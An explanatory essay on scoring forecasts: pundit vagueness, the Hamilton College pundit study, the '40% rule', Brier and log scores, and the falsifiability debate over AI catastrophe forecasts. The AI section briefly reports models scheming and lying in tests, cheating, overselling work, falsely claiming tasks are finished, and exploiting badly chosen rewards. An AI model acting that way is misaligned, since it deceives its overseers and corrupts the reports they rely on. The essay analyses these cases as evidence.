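Intelligence analysts have managers who could grade them, but hardly anyone keeps a record of the forecasts that newspaper columnists and talk-show guests make in public. Philip Tetlock has long complained that pundits' language makes it almost impossible to keep one. He told Big Think that we know virtually nothing about how well famous pundits forecast because they "virtually never make falsifiable forecasts". They say that something "could" happen, which is true both of an asteroid vaporising us all in the next 24 hours and of the sun rising tomorrow. Pundits can then take credit if the event happens, and say they only called it possible if it doesn't.

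Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, compares the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman with Bill Flack, a retired irrigation specialist from Nebraska. Flack gave probabilities for hundreds of questions in a four-year tournament sponsored by US intelligence, and neutral umpires scored them, so we know he is an excellent forecaster. Friedman warned in the 1990s that expanding NATO eastward could set off a nationalist backlash in Russia. But people asked what "could" means on its own give answers from about 10% to about 85%, so nobody can score the warning.

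Tetlock concludes only that we can't tell whether the columnist forecasts well or badly. In *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, Tetlock and Gardner praise him for asking good questions, some of which they have adapted for tournaments. One was whether Iraq was the way it was because of Saddam Hussein, or Saddam was the way he was because of Iraq.

Vagueness protects pundits when events surprise them, and a forecasting tournament would remove that protection. People expect a famous expert to beat an unknown hydrologist, so the expert gains little by winning and could easily lose. When Tetlock and Gardner invited well-known pundits to take part, more than 90% declined. Some replied that they weren't in the prediction business, a claim Tetlock calls wrongheaded.

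A forecast made in bold language can still be unfalsifiable if it doesn't define the event. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* quotes an article in which Tetlock and a co-author discuss former Vice President Dick Cheney's prediction that the 2015 nuclear deal "will lead to a nuclear-armed Iran". Cheney didn't hedge, but he gave no date, so the prediction can never be proved wrong.

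### Putting numbers in pundits' mouths

In late 2015 Tetlock proposed, in *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits*, to score pundits whether or not they cooperated. Politically balanced panels of readers would estimate what probability a pundit's words conveyed, much as Lehner and colleagues had done with intelligence reports. Superforecasters would forecast the same events. The organisers would publish both sets of probabilities and invite pundits to correct any reading they thought unfair.

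One trial used an essay in which former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers wrote that "the risks tilt heavily toward inflation rates below official targets". The panel read this as 70–99%, centred on 85%, and the superforecasters said 72%. If inflation stayed below target, Summers would get a Brier score of 0.02 and the superforecasters 0.08. If it didn't, he would get 0.72 and they would get 0.52. On average, Summers would have the better (lower) score if the true probability was above 78.5%, halfway between the two forecasts.

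The quoted sentence doesn't specify a country or a date, so the organisers would have to supply both, along with the probability. They also planned to assign each phrase the midpoint of its range, so "distinct possibility", which readers sometimes took to mean anything from 20% to 80%, would count as 50%. Tetlock wanted pundits to give numbers themselves, and any who objected to the 50% could replace it with their own.

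In March 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave Tetlock $500,000 for his forecasting work, with this project as one of two likely uses. It also published a forecast giving a 50% chance that the project would convert at least five additional vague predictions by the end of the year. That forecast would score 0.25 whatever happened, but it specified a probability, a threshold and a date.

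### Twenty-six pundits and a dictionary

In 2011, five students at Hamilton College in New York State tried to score pundits. *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, by Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues, examined predictions from September 2007 to December 2008, a period that included a presidential election and a financial crisis.

The students started with 22 of the most widely read US columnists and 36 people who had appeared at least five times on the main Sunday-morning political shows. Two people were on both lists, which left 56. They drew names at random and, for each person, read 20 randomly chosen columns or the transcripts of up to 20 television appearances. If someone had made fewer than five testable predictions, the students replaced them with another name drawn at random. This was practical, but it excluded the pundits Tetlock complains about most.

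To measure how strongly a pundit had predicted something, the students built a dictionary of predictive words, scored from 1 (the event could not happen) to 5 (it certainly would), with 3 as a hedge. When a new word came up, each student rated it, and the average determined its score. They removed "would" because speakers mostly used it for hypothetical situations.

Two students independently coded each pundit's predictions, then agreed on a final list and dropped whatever they couldn't test, such as the columnist Maureen Dowd's "Obama will never be at his best around Hillary". They also dropped conditional predictions whose condition was never met, including one that began with Sarah Palin becoming president. They were right to drop these, because nobody can know what would have followed. The paper's reason, that such predictions are inaccurate by default, is odd, since it would justify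 counting them as wrong instead.

The Hamilton College study counted some very vague claims as predictions. It lists Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson's "We will work through this" as one of his, though he didn't say by when, or what would count as working through it.

A pundit earned one point for leaning the right way, lost one for leaning the wrong way and got nothing for a hedge:

$$\text{score} = 10 \times \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{right} + \text{wrong} + \text{hedged}} .$$

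The economist and columnist Paul Krugman made 17 predictions, of which 15 were right, one was wrong and one was a hedge. His score was therefore 10 × (15 − 1)/17 = 8.2, the highest of the 26. The students called scores above 5 "good", scores from 0 to 5 "bad" and negative scores "ugly".

| Pundit | Right | Wrong | Hedged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Krugman | 15 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Kathleen Parker | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6.7 |
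| Nancy Pelosi | 20 | 3 | 4 | 6.3 |
| George Will | 18 | 14 | 16 | 0.8 |
| Sam Donaldson | 7 | 9 | 9 | −0.8 |
| Lindsey Graham | 13 | 27 | 1 | −3.4 |
| Cal Thomas | 1 | 14 | 0 | −8.7 |

### Were they no better than a coin?

The students' tallies for all 26 pundits add up to 229 right predictions, 130 wrong ones and 77 hedges. When these pundits took a side, they were right 64% of the time. Yet the students concluded that pundits as a group do no better than a coin flip, and Hamilton College headlined the finding *Pundits as Accurate as Coin Toss According to Study*.

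Some pundits scored worse than a coin partly because the students compared correct predictions with all predictions, including hedges, so a hedge counted as a miss. George Will was right on 18 of 48 predictions, which the students marked as significantly worse than a coin. But he took a side on only 32 and was right on 18 of those, slightly more than half. Hedges also put Sam Donaldson of ABC in the "worse than a coin" group.

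The paper reports that six pundits did significantly better than a coin and four did significantly worse. If we leave out the hedges and call a result significant when a coin-flipper would do at least as well, or at least as badly, less than 5% of the time, nine pundits did significantly better and two did significantly worse. The college's press release also gives nine and two. So the verdict on several pundits depends on whether we count a hedge as an error or an abstention.

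These tests also treat every prediction as a separate coin flip, but many of the predictions depended on the same election. Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator and a friend of John McCain, predicted in several different ways that McCain would win the presidency. McCain's loss made all of those predictions wrong and many Democrats' predictions right. The students found that liberals still did better after the election predictions were removed, but the students were cautious about extending this result to other years.

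### What the score rewards

Wheaton (2011) objected in *How Accurate Is Your Pundit?* that the score ignores how many predictions someone made. Kathleen Parker made only six predictions but finished above Nancy Pelosi. Excluding hedges, Parker was right four times out of four, which a coin-flipper would manage one time in 16. Pelosi was right 20 times out of 23, and a coin-flipper would do at least that well about one time in 4,000.

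A bigger difficulty is that the score ignores how confident a pundit is. A pundit who believes that an event has probability $p$ earns $2p - 1$ points on average by saying that it will happen, so, as with the absolute error, anyone with even a slight leaning does best by taking a side. This discourages hedging, but a pundit who believes 51% and one who believes 99% do best with the same answer, and saying "probably" scores the same as saying "certainly".

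In *Scoring the pundits* (2011), a blogger who signs as Daniel and makes predictions for a living points out that card-counters at blackjack lose more than half their hands but make money because they bet heavily when the odds favour them. The Hamilton score gives every prediction the same weight.

The Hamilton score ignores how confident each prediction was. Suppose two pundits each make ten predictions and get seven right. The first says "will" about the seven that come true and "probably" about the three that don't. The second says "probably" about the seven that come true and "will" about the three that don't. Both get a Hamilton score of 4. If we read "will" as 100% and "probably" as 75%, the first has a Brier score of 0.17 and the second has 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. The students could have scored this difference, because their dictionary had separate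 ratings for "probably" (4) and "will" (5), but they judged that the direction of each prediction was accurate enough.

The rule also can't separate a pundit who never commits from one who bluffs:

| Pundit | Expected Hamilton score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges every time, read as 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Tosses a coin, then says "will" or "won't" | 0 | 0.50 |
| Predicts only certainties, with "will" | 10 | 0 |

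The coin-flipper is right half the time, with a penalty of 0, and wrong half the time, with a penalty of 1. Neither pundit knows anything, but the coin-flipper pretends to, and readers who believe the forecasts may act on them. Daniel thinks people who pretend to know do more damage than those who are merely wrong.

Hedges add to the denominator of a pundit's score but not the numerator, so they move every score towards zero, which lowers a good pundit's score and raises a bad one's. Fifteen extra hedges would have cut Krugman's score from 8.2 to 4.4 but raised the columnist Cal Thomas's from −8.7 to −4.3. A pundit who hedged on everything would have finished ahead of five of the 26.

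Neither rule in the table deals with the pundit who predicts only certainties, the same problem as with Finley's tornadoes. Donaldson and colleagues concede that several people on the "good" list made easy predictions. The columnist David Brooks got full marks for saying that economic "oversight" would "be put in place" after the financial crisis. Senator Chuck Schumer sometimes predicted that the Democratic primary would have a clear winner by a certain date, without saying who. One of Daniel's readers noted that a 2002 prediction that someone would kill Osama bin Laden within nine years would score the same as one naming the year, the country and the American forces who did it. Another replied that editors would never print columns saying that China will continue to grow next year. That limits how much an ordinary columnist can rely on easy predictions, but perhaps not how much a Treasury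 secretary can.

The score also doesn't account for timing. Sam Donaldson picked Hillary Clinton for the Democratic nomination four months before the first vote, while Graham was still predicting a McCain victory two days before the election, despite clear polls. Each wrong prediction subtracted one point.

### The 40% rule

Pundits can give a number and still keep the advantages of saying "could". Validea's *The 40% Rule in Forecasting* quotes a 2018 Wall Street Journal article on a favourite tactic of Wall Street analysts, giving a dramatic event a 40% chance. Elfenbein's *A 40% Chance* (2018) quotes the market strategist Peter Tchir explaining how it works. For example, an analyst might give the Dow Jones index a 40% chance of reaching 30,000 by the end of the year. If it does, the analyst can claim to have told everyone it could happen, and if it doesn't, the analyst never said it was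 likely.

The trick depends on changing the baseline once the outcome is known. When nearly everyone else puts the chance at 5%, a forecast of 40% is remarkable, and the pundit compares it with that 5% if the event happens. If the event doesn't happen, the pundit compares the 40% with 50% and points out that the odds were always against it. A score with a fixed baseline prevents this. Under the relative log score from the section on Scott Alexander, with 5% as the baseline, the pundit gains 2.08 points if the event happens and loses 0.46 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 5%, the pundit loses an average of 0.33 points per forecast.

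The Brier score penalises the exaggeration as well. If the true chance is 5%, a forecast of 40% has an expected score of

$$0.05 \times 0.6^2 + 0.95 \times 0.4^2 = 0.17,$$

whereas the honest 5% has an expected score of 0.0475. The difference is the square of the 35-point exaggeration. However, 0.17 still looks respectable next to the 0.25 for always saying 50%, so a pundit who exaggerates rare dangers can seem skilled to anyone who uses that comparison.

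The economist Nouriel Roubini, famous for predicting the financial crisis, said in 2010 that the United States had a 40% chance of falling back into recession. It didn't. Roubini later told the Journal that he didn't remember the forecast but would "not rule out" having "committed the sin of the 40% rule", and added that everybody had.

Listeners may treat a forecast as a "maybe" even when the numbers are well above 50%. Tetlock reports that President Obama's advisers gave probabilities from 35% to 95% that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound, with a median of about 75%, yet Obama said it sounded like a coin flip. Tetlock suspects that if friends had given Obama the same numbers for Duke to win a basketball game, he would have called it three to one in Duke's favour.

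### How many forecasts it takes to expose a hedger

One failed 40% forecast exposes nobody, since an honest forecaster expects six in ten to fail. Twenty are another matter. If 20 unrelated events each really had a 40% chance, about eight should happen, and the probability that none or only one does is

$$0.6^{20} + 20 \times 0.4 \times 0.6^{19} \approx 0.0005,$$

or about 0.05%. If the true chance of each was 5%, a result that low would be quite ordinary, with a probability of 74%.

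The more a pundit exaggerates, the fewer forecasts we need to detect it. Suppose we reject the claim of 40% when so few events happen that the result would occur less than 5% of the time if the true chance were 40%. The last three columns show the chance of catching a pundit who says 40% when the true chance is 5%, 20% or 30%.

| Forecasts at 40% | Reject if this many or fewer happen | True chance 5% | True chance 20% | True chance 30% |
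|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 74% | 26% | 12% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 38% | 15% |
| 20 | 3 | 98% | 41% | 11% |
| 50 | 13 | over 99% | 89% | 33% |
| 100 | 31 | over 99% | over 99% | 63% |

(The chance of catching small exaggerations dips at 20 because the cutoff must be a whole number, which makes the test a little stricter there.)

Ten forecasts are usually enough to expose a pundit who says 40% when the real chance is 5%, but even 100 may not expose one who says 40% when the real chance is 30%. With fewer than six forecasts, no result can count against the pundit by this standard. A pundit who makes two dramatic forecasts a year would need three years to reach six and ten years to reach 20, and someone would have to record them all.

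The calculation also assumes that the events are unrelated. A pundit who gives 40% to a recession, a stock-market crash and a wave of bank failures has made closer to one forecast than three, and repeating the recession forecast every few months adds little. Twenty such forecasts could all fail because one recession didn't happen, which is much weaker evidence against the pundit than 20 unrelated failures.

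Sometimes 40% is the right answer. Weather forecasters routinely give it, and few people accuse them of hedging. Roubini's forecast may have been a good one, and the lack of a recession is only weak evidence against it. Forecasters who believe the probability is 40% and say so can expect a Brier score of 0.24. If they say the event won't happen to avoid being accused of hedging, their expected score worsens to 0.40, because they would be wrong two times in five.

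## Predictions of AI catastrophe: the dispute over falsifiability

If the worst forecasts about AI come true, nobody will be left to check them, as people could check Roubini's recession forecast within a few years. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms people at almost everything. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that today's training methods give AI systems odd preferences that nobody chose, and that a superintelligence trained the same way would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

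In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that this way of arguing is closer to theology than to science. They founded Mechanize, a company that builds simulated work tasks for training AI models and aims to automate the whole economy. They could lose their business if governments halted AI development, as the book urges. Yudkowsky and Soares also have a stake, since their institute exists largely to warn of this danger.

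### What the essay asks for

The book's title makes a forecast that could be tested. If a superintelligence existed and people were still alive, that would count heavily against the forecast, provided someone had decided beforehand what counts as a superintelligence and how long to wait. Barnett and colleagues want a theory of AI training that also makes testable predictions about the weaker systems that come earlier. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence, but they call a theory without any testable predictions about earlier systems "functionally unfalsifiable".

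Barnett and colleagues mainly object to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat today's chatbots. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same could be said of anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but we don't take that idea seriously without specific evidence.

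The cookie example is a good one, but it doesn't quite support Barnett and colleagues' point. A poisoner and a generous coworker would both bring cookies, so we can't tell from the cookies which one we have. We trust the coworker because many people have brought food to offices and almost none of them poisoned it. We have no such record for superintelligences, so the two sides disagree about what to assume before the evidence comes in.

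Barnett and colleagues also criticise Yudkowsky and Soares's record. They argue that the pair didn't foresee language models, or predict that systems this capable would be so easy to make friendly, yet have always found their theory compatible with new developments. But they add that we rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which they think the theory would most naturally predict. If the theory does predict such plots, it is falsifiable, and how rarely we catch them is some evidence against it. Defenders of the book say it doesn't predict them, because an AI too weak to win has little reason to try. In that case, well-behaved chatbots aren't evidence against the theory.

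### Knowing the end but not the path

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes a passage from their book that separates "hard calls" about the future from "easy calls". Nobody can predict which lottery numbers will come up, but it is an easy call that your ticket won't win. An amateur playing a top chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that they will lose. We can't say in which minute a radioactive atom with a one-minute half-life will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is only about one in a billion billion.

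These examples show that a theory can correctly predict an outcome without predicting many of the steps before it. But we trust such predictions about lottery tickets, chess games and atoms because people have observed a great many of each. People who can predict an outcome can usually also predict something that happens before it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next month, and climate scientists who make projections for 2100 also make them for 2040. A theory of AI catastrophe may be an exception, but then its supporters need some other reason for great confidence, and so far they have offered mostly arguments and analogies.

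A second reply is that the doubters' view is just as hard to refute in advance. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through a middle stage in which it can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and they expect people to notice and fix problems during that stage. Nothing we observe today could refute the claim that fixing problems as they appear will keep working once an AI is strong enough to win.

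No number of years without an AI catastrophe can refute "it will happen some day", whereas a catastrophe tomorrow would refute "it will never happen". But years without a catastrophe still provide a little evidence if the forecasters give numbers. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% a year and another at 0.01%. Ten years without one would lower the odds of the first view against the second by about 18%, and 69 years would cut them to a quarter. If the first person thinks the danger begins only when a superintelligence exists, the years before that aren't evidence against their view.

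### Unfalsifiable compared with what?

Evidence can also test a theory against one rival and be useless against another. We can make this exact. If A and B are two views and E is something we might observe, then

$$\text{new odds of A against B} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{probability of E according to A}}{\text{probability of E according to B}} .$$

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio.

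| Probability of the observation under A and B | Odds of A multiply by, if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% and 20% | 4 | 1/4 |
| 99% and 90% | 1.1 | 1/10 |

In the first row, neither outcome gives anyone a reason to change their view. In the second, someone who thought the two views equally likely would raise their probability for A to 80% if the event happened and lower it to 20% if it didn't. In the third, a successful prediction would barely raise confidence in A, but a failed one would lower it sharply.

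Suppose we think three views are equally likely: that powerful AI is many decades away, that it is coming soon and will be safe, and that it is coming soon and will kill us. We then see an AI achievement that had a 5% probability under the first view and 50% under each of the others. The probability of the first view falls from 33% to about 5%, while the other two each rise to about 48%. People who feared catastrophe can fairly claim a successful prediction against those who thought powerful AI was far off, but not against those who expected it soon and thought it would be safe.

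Barnett and colleagues think AI can become very powerful and stay safe, so listing people who wrongly thought powerful AI was decades away doesn't rebut their view. For the same reason, their claim that predictions of AI catastrophe are unfalsifiable is incomplete until they name the rival view.

### Three predictions and how they turned out

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, looked for a disagreement they could express as probabilities. Christiano recorded the result in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They disagreed about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%.

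In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each had a system that solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). Yudkowsky had given an AI gold a probability of 0.16 and Christiano 0.08, so the result shifted the odds towards Yudkowsky by a factor of two. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or 1.1.

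Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, however, and a forecast of 50% would have given the outcome about three times the probability that Yudkowsky gave it. The result also has little to do with catastrophe. Christiano takes that danger seriously too, and wrote beforehand that the bet didn't bear much on "deep facts about intelligence". Epoch AI thought the medals revealed little even about AI's progress in mathematics, because the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved.

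The two also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could take a bigger risk, but found no clear disagreement that would be resolved in time. Yudkowsky named some developments that seemed more likely on Christiano's view, including a world economy that doubles within four years and $10 trillion spent on training a single model. Neither has happened as of December 2026, but neither man expected them this early, so their absence does little to support either man's view.

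The supplement to the book predicts that if AIs have "alien drives" that only roughly match what their developers wanted, they will behave well in ordinary use and badly in unusual situations. It lists six cases, including an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scheming and lying in tests, xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots feeding users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and distinctly human, since some people also scheme, flatter and admire Hitler.

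Neither the book nor the essay gives a probability that anyone had assigned to such cases beforehand, so we can only guess at the likelihood ratio, which is probably close to 1. "Human drives" could explain almost any behaviour, because people have done nearly everything. The supplement also has stranger examples that the essay doesn't discuss, such as a Claude model that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. On the other side, researchers knew long ago that AI systems exploit badly chosen rewards. In a discussion of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader cites a 1998 experiment in which a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards a goal but not penalised for moving away, so it rode in circles. Anyone who knew that literature could have predicted more cases like these.

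Still, the theory could have lost support here. Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares would have given 99% to serious misbehaviour in unusual situations and their critics 90%, as in the last row of the table. Then the scandals barely raise the odds in favour of their theory, but a spotless record would have cut those odds tenfold. If they count the scandals as evidence for the theory, they have to accept that a spotless record would have been evidence against it.

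Barnett and colleagues themselves predict that developers can keep making AI safer by releasing it, watching for problems and patching them. They point out that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Others dispute how well patching has worked. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that current systems often cheat, oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks. It acknowledges that many people, especially at AI companies, think these systems are well aligned.

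Even if developers made such cheating rare, that would be weak evidence against catastrophe, because Yudkowsky and Soares also expect training to improve surface behaviour. For a better test, both sides would have to specify in advance a kind of task, a cheating rate, and their probabilities that next year's models will stay below that rate.

### Can anyone show skill at forecasting extinction?

Many people state the danger as a number. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts, superforecasters and others spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Their probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were:

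| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report these figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), and argue that governments shouldn't take any of them too seriously. An insurer can estimate your risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. Forecasters of extinction by AI have neither comparable past events nor a reliable model, so they can point only to a good record on other questions.

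Narayanan and Kapoor also reject relying on forecasters' track records. They argue that being good at calling elections doesn't show skill at forecasting alien landings, and that AI catastrophe is also unlike anything forecasters have been scored on. They add that scoring rules barely penalize a forecaster for exaggerating rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for the better one to have a 95% chance of scoring higher under the log score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

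These numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, which lets luck outweigh the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if the organisers asked only about events that rare.

Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, and if 1% were right, the chance of that would be only 5%. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call such exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable". But their objection about elections and aliens still stands, because 300 questions about floods and bank failures could reveal a general habit of exaggerating, but not whether the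 forecaster exaggerates the danger from AI.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends the use of these probabilities. Hickman works for Metaculus, whose product the paper is also defending, and used to work for the Forecasting Research Institute. Hickman argues that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too, only in words. They write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk, and Hickman asks by how much. One of their readers objects that if the probabilities are too uncertain to justify restrictions, they are also too uncertain to support that claim. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a reason to demand more evidence from supporters of restrictions, but it doesn't make Narayanan and Kapoor's own forecast any better founded.

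Hickman also recalls Metaculus's question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The community forecast was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January, when President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. The numbers were easier to follow than the verbal predictions, but that question was resolved within eleven weeks, after which anyone could score the forecasters.

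### A score that nobody collects

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster lives to receive the score. Suppose you believe that the chance of extinction is $p$ and report $q$. If humanity survives, you pay the Brier penalty $q^2$. If it doesn't, the penalty can't matter to you. The expected penalty that you care about is therefore

$$(1-p)\,q^2 ,$$

which is lowest at $q = 0$ whatever you believe. The log score has the same flaw. Someone who cared only about the score would always report 0%, so people who report 3% or 12% must have other motives. They may simply be honest, or, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect of some in the AI safety community, they may want to show commitment to the cause.

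Humanity's survival to 2100 is the only outcome that anyone could score, and it would hardly separate the forecasters. The median probability of survival was 99.62% among superforecasters and 97% among AI experts. The likelihood ratio is 1.03, so even after three-quarters of a century, survival would barely shift the odds in favor of the superforecasters' estimate.

Long delays weaken the incentive to forecast honestly even when everyone expects to survive. If a prize shrinks by $100 times the Brier penalty, a forecaster who believes 3% but says 12% expects to win 0.09² × $100, or 81 cents, less than by saying 3%. If the organisers pay out in 2100 and money earns 5% a year, that loss is worth about 2 cents today. Saying 3% still gives the highest expected prize, but almost any small advantage from saying 12% now would outweigh the 2 cents.

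Ordinary bets don't help either, because the worried side can't spend its winnings after a catastrophe. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, two readers explored a bet in which the doubter would pay the worried person, say, $1,000 now and get back a larger sum in 2035. The doubter estimated that the money would otherwise grow 1.92 times and allowed for a 25% chance of not being repaid, so the repayment would have to be 1.92/0.75 = 2.56 times the original sum. A borrower who fully intends to pay gains from those terms only if they think there is more than a 25% chance that money will have stopped mattering by 2035. Forecasters at 3% and 0.38% would both turn the bet down, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Nor can it be used to distinguish a pessimist from an optimist who expects AI to make everyone so rich that the debt is trivial.

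### Questions that settle sooner

Organisers can instead ask about nearer events that bear on the distant one. Hickman argues that if the pace of AI progress consistently surprises someone, we should trust them less when they say that AI is all hype. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasting AI milestones is worthwhile, but warn that making a question precise enough to settle can stop it from measuring what people care about. For example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is weak evidence about whether AI could even replace workers.

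Short-range questions may also reward the wrong habits. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) points out that "predict no change" can work well until something changes. Suppose a pandemic or similar disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. Until the first disaster, a forecaster who says 0.1% every year will outscore one who says 2%, and there is a two-thirds chance that 20 years will pass without one. Under the log score, a single disaster then cancels the lead built up over more than 150 quiet years. A track record on AI milestones from a few calm years could therefore favour forecasters who ignore rare dangers.

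Forecasters can make the link between near and distant events explicit by saying in advance how much a near event would change their forecast of a distant one. Before the Olympiad result, Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap to very powerful AI, from 30% to 50%. This implies that a gold medal was about 2.3 times as likely if such a leap was coming as it was otherwise. Critics can dispute that ratio much more easily than a general sense of alarm, though winning the medal doesn't test whether the ratio was right.

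We can at least check conditional forecasts for consistency without waiting for the events. Hickman imagines someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, this person raises the risk of catastrophe to one in a thousand. Hickman calls this a tenfold update, but it is a thousandfold update and contradicts the person's earlier numbers. If an event had a 1% chance, learning that it happened can multiply the probability of anything else by at most 100, so the risk can rise only to one in 10,000. The error doesn't weaken Hickman's case for conditional forecasts.

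Conditional forecasts can also separate the danger from our response to it. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers notes that a low probability of extinction by asteroid might only mean that we expect to deflect it. A single probability of extinction by AI also combines the danger with our expected response. A policymaker would learn more from two probabilities, one that assumes strict safeguards and one that assumes none. However, only one of those conditions can come true, and we still couldn't usefully score the extinction forecast attached to it.

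The tournament used a different substitute, called reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts, so organisers can calculate the scores as soon as everyone has answered. It relies on the idea that the best way to guess what other careful people will say is to work out the right answer yourself. In some real-world tests, including one on the effects of COVID-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

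That idea is doubtful when there is little evidence to work from. If you believe the risk is 10% but expect the others' median to be 0.38%, your best report is 0.38%. If all the forecasters share a mistake, they will score well by repeating it. In practice, the incentive didn't produce agreement. The tournament's report says that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and with money on offer for persuading others. A follow-up study traced much of the disagreement about AI to fundamental differences in worldview. In the next tournament, estimates could converge without anybody having learned more about AI, because participants will have seen the published medians and can expect one another to stay close to them.
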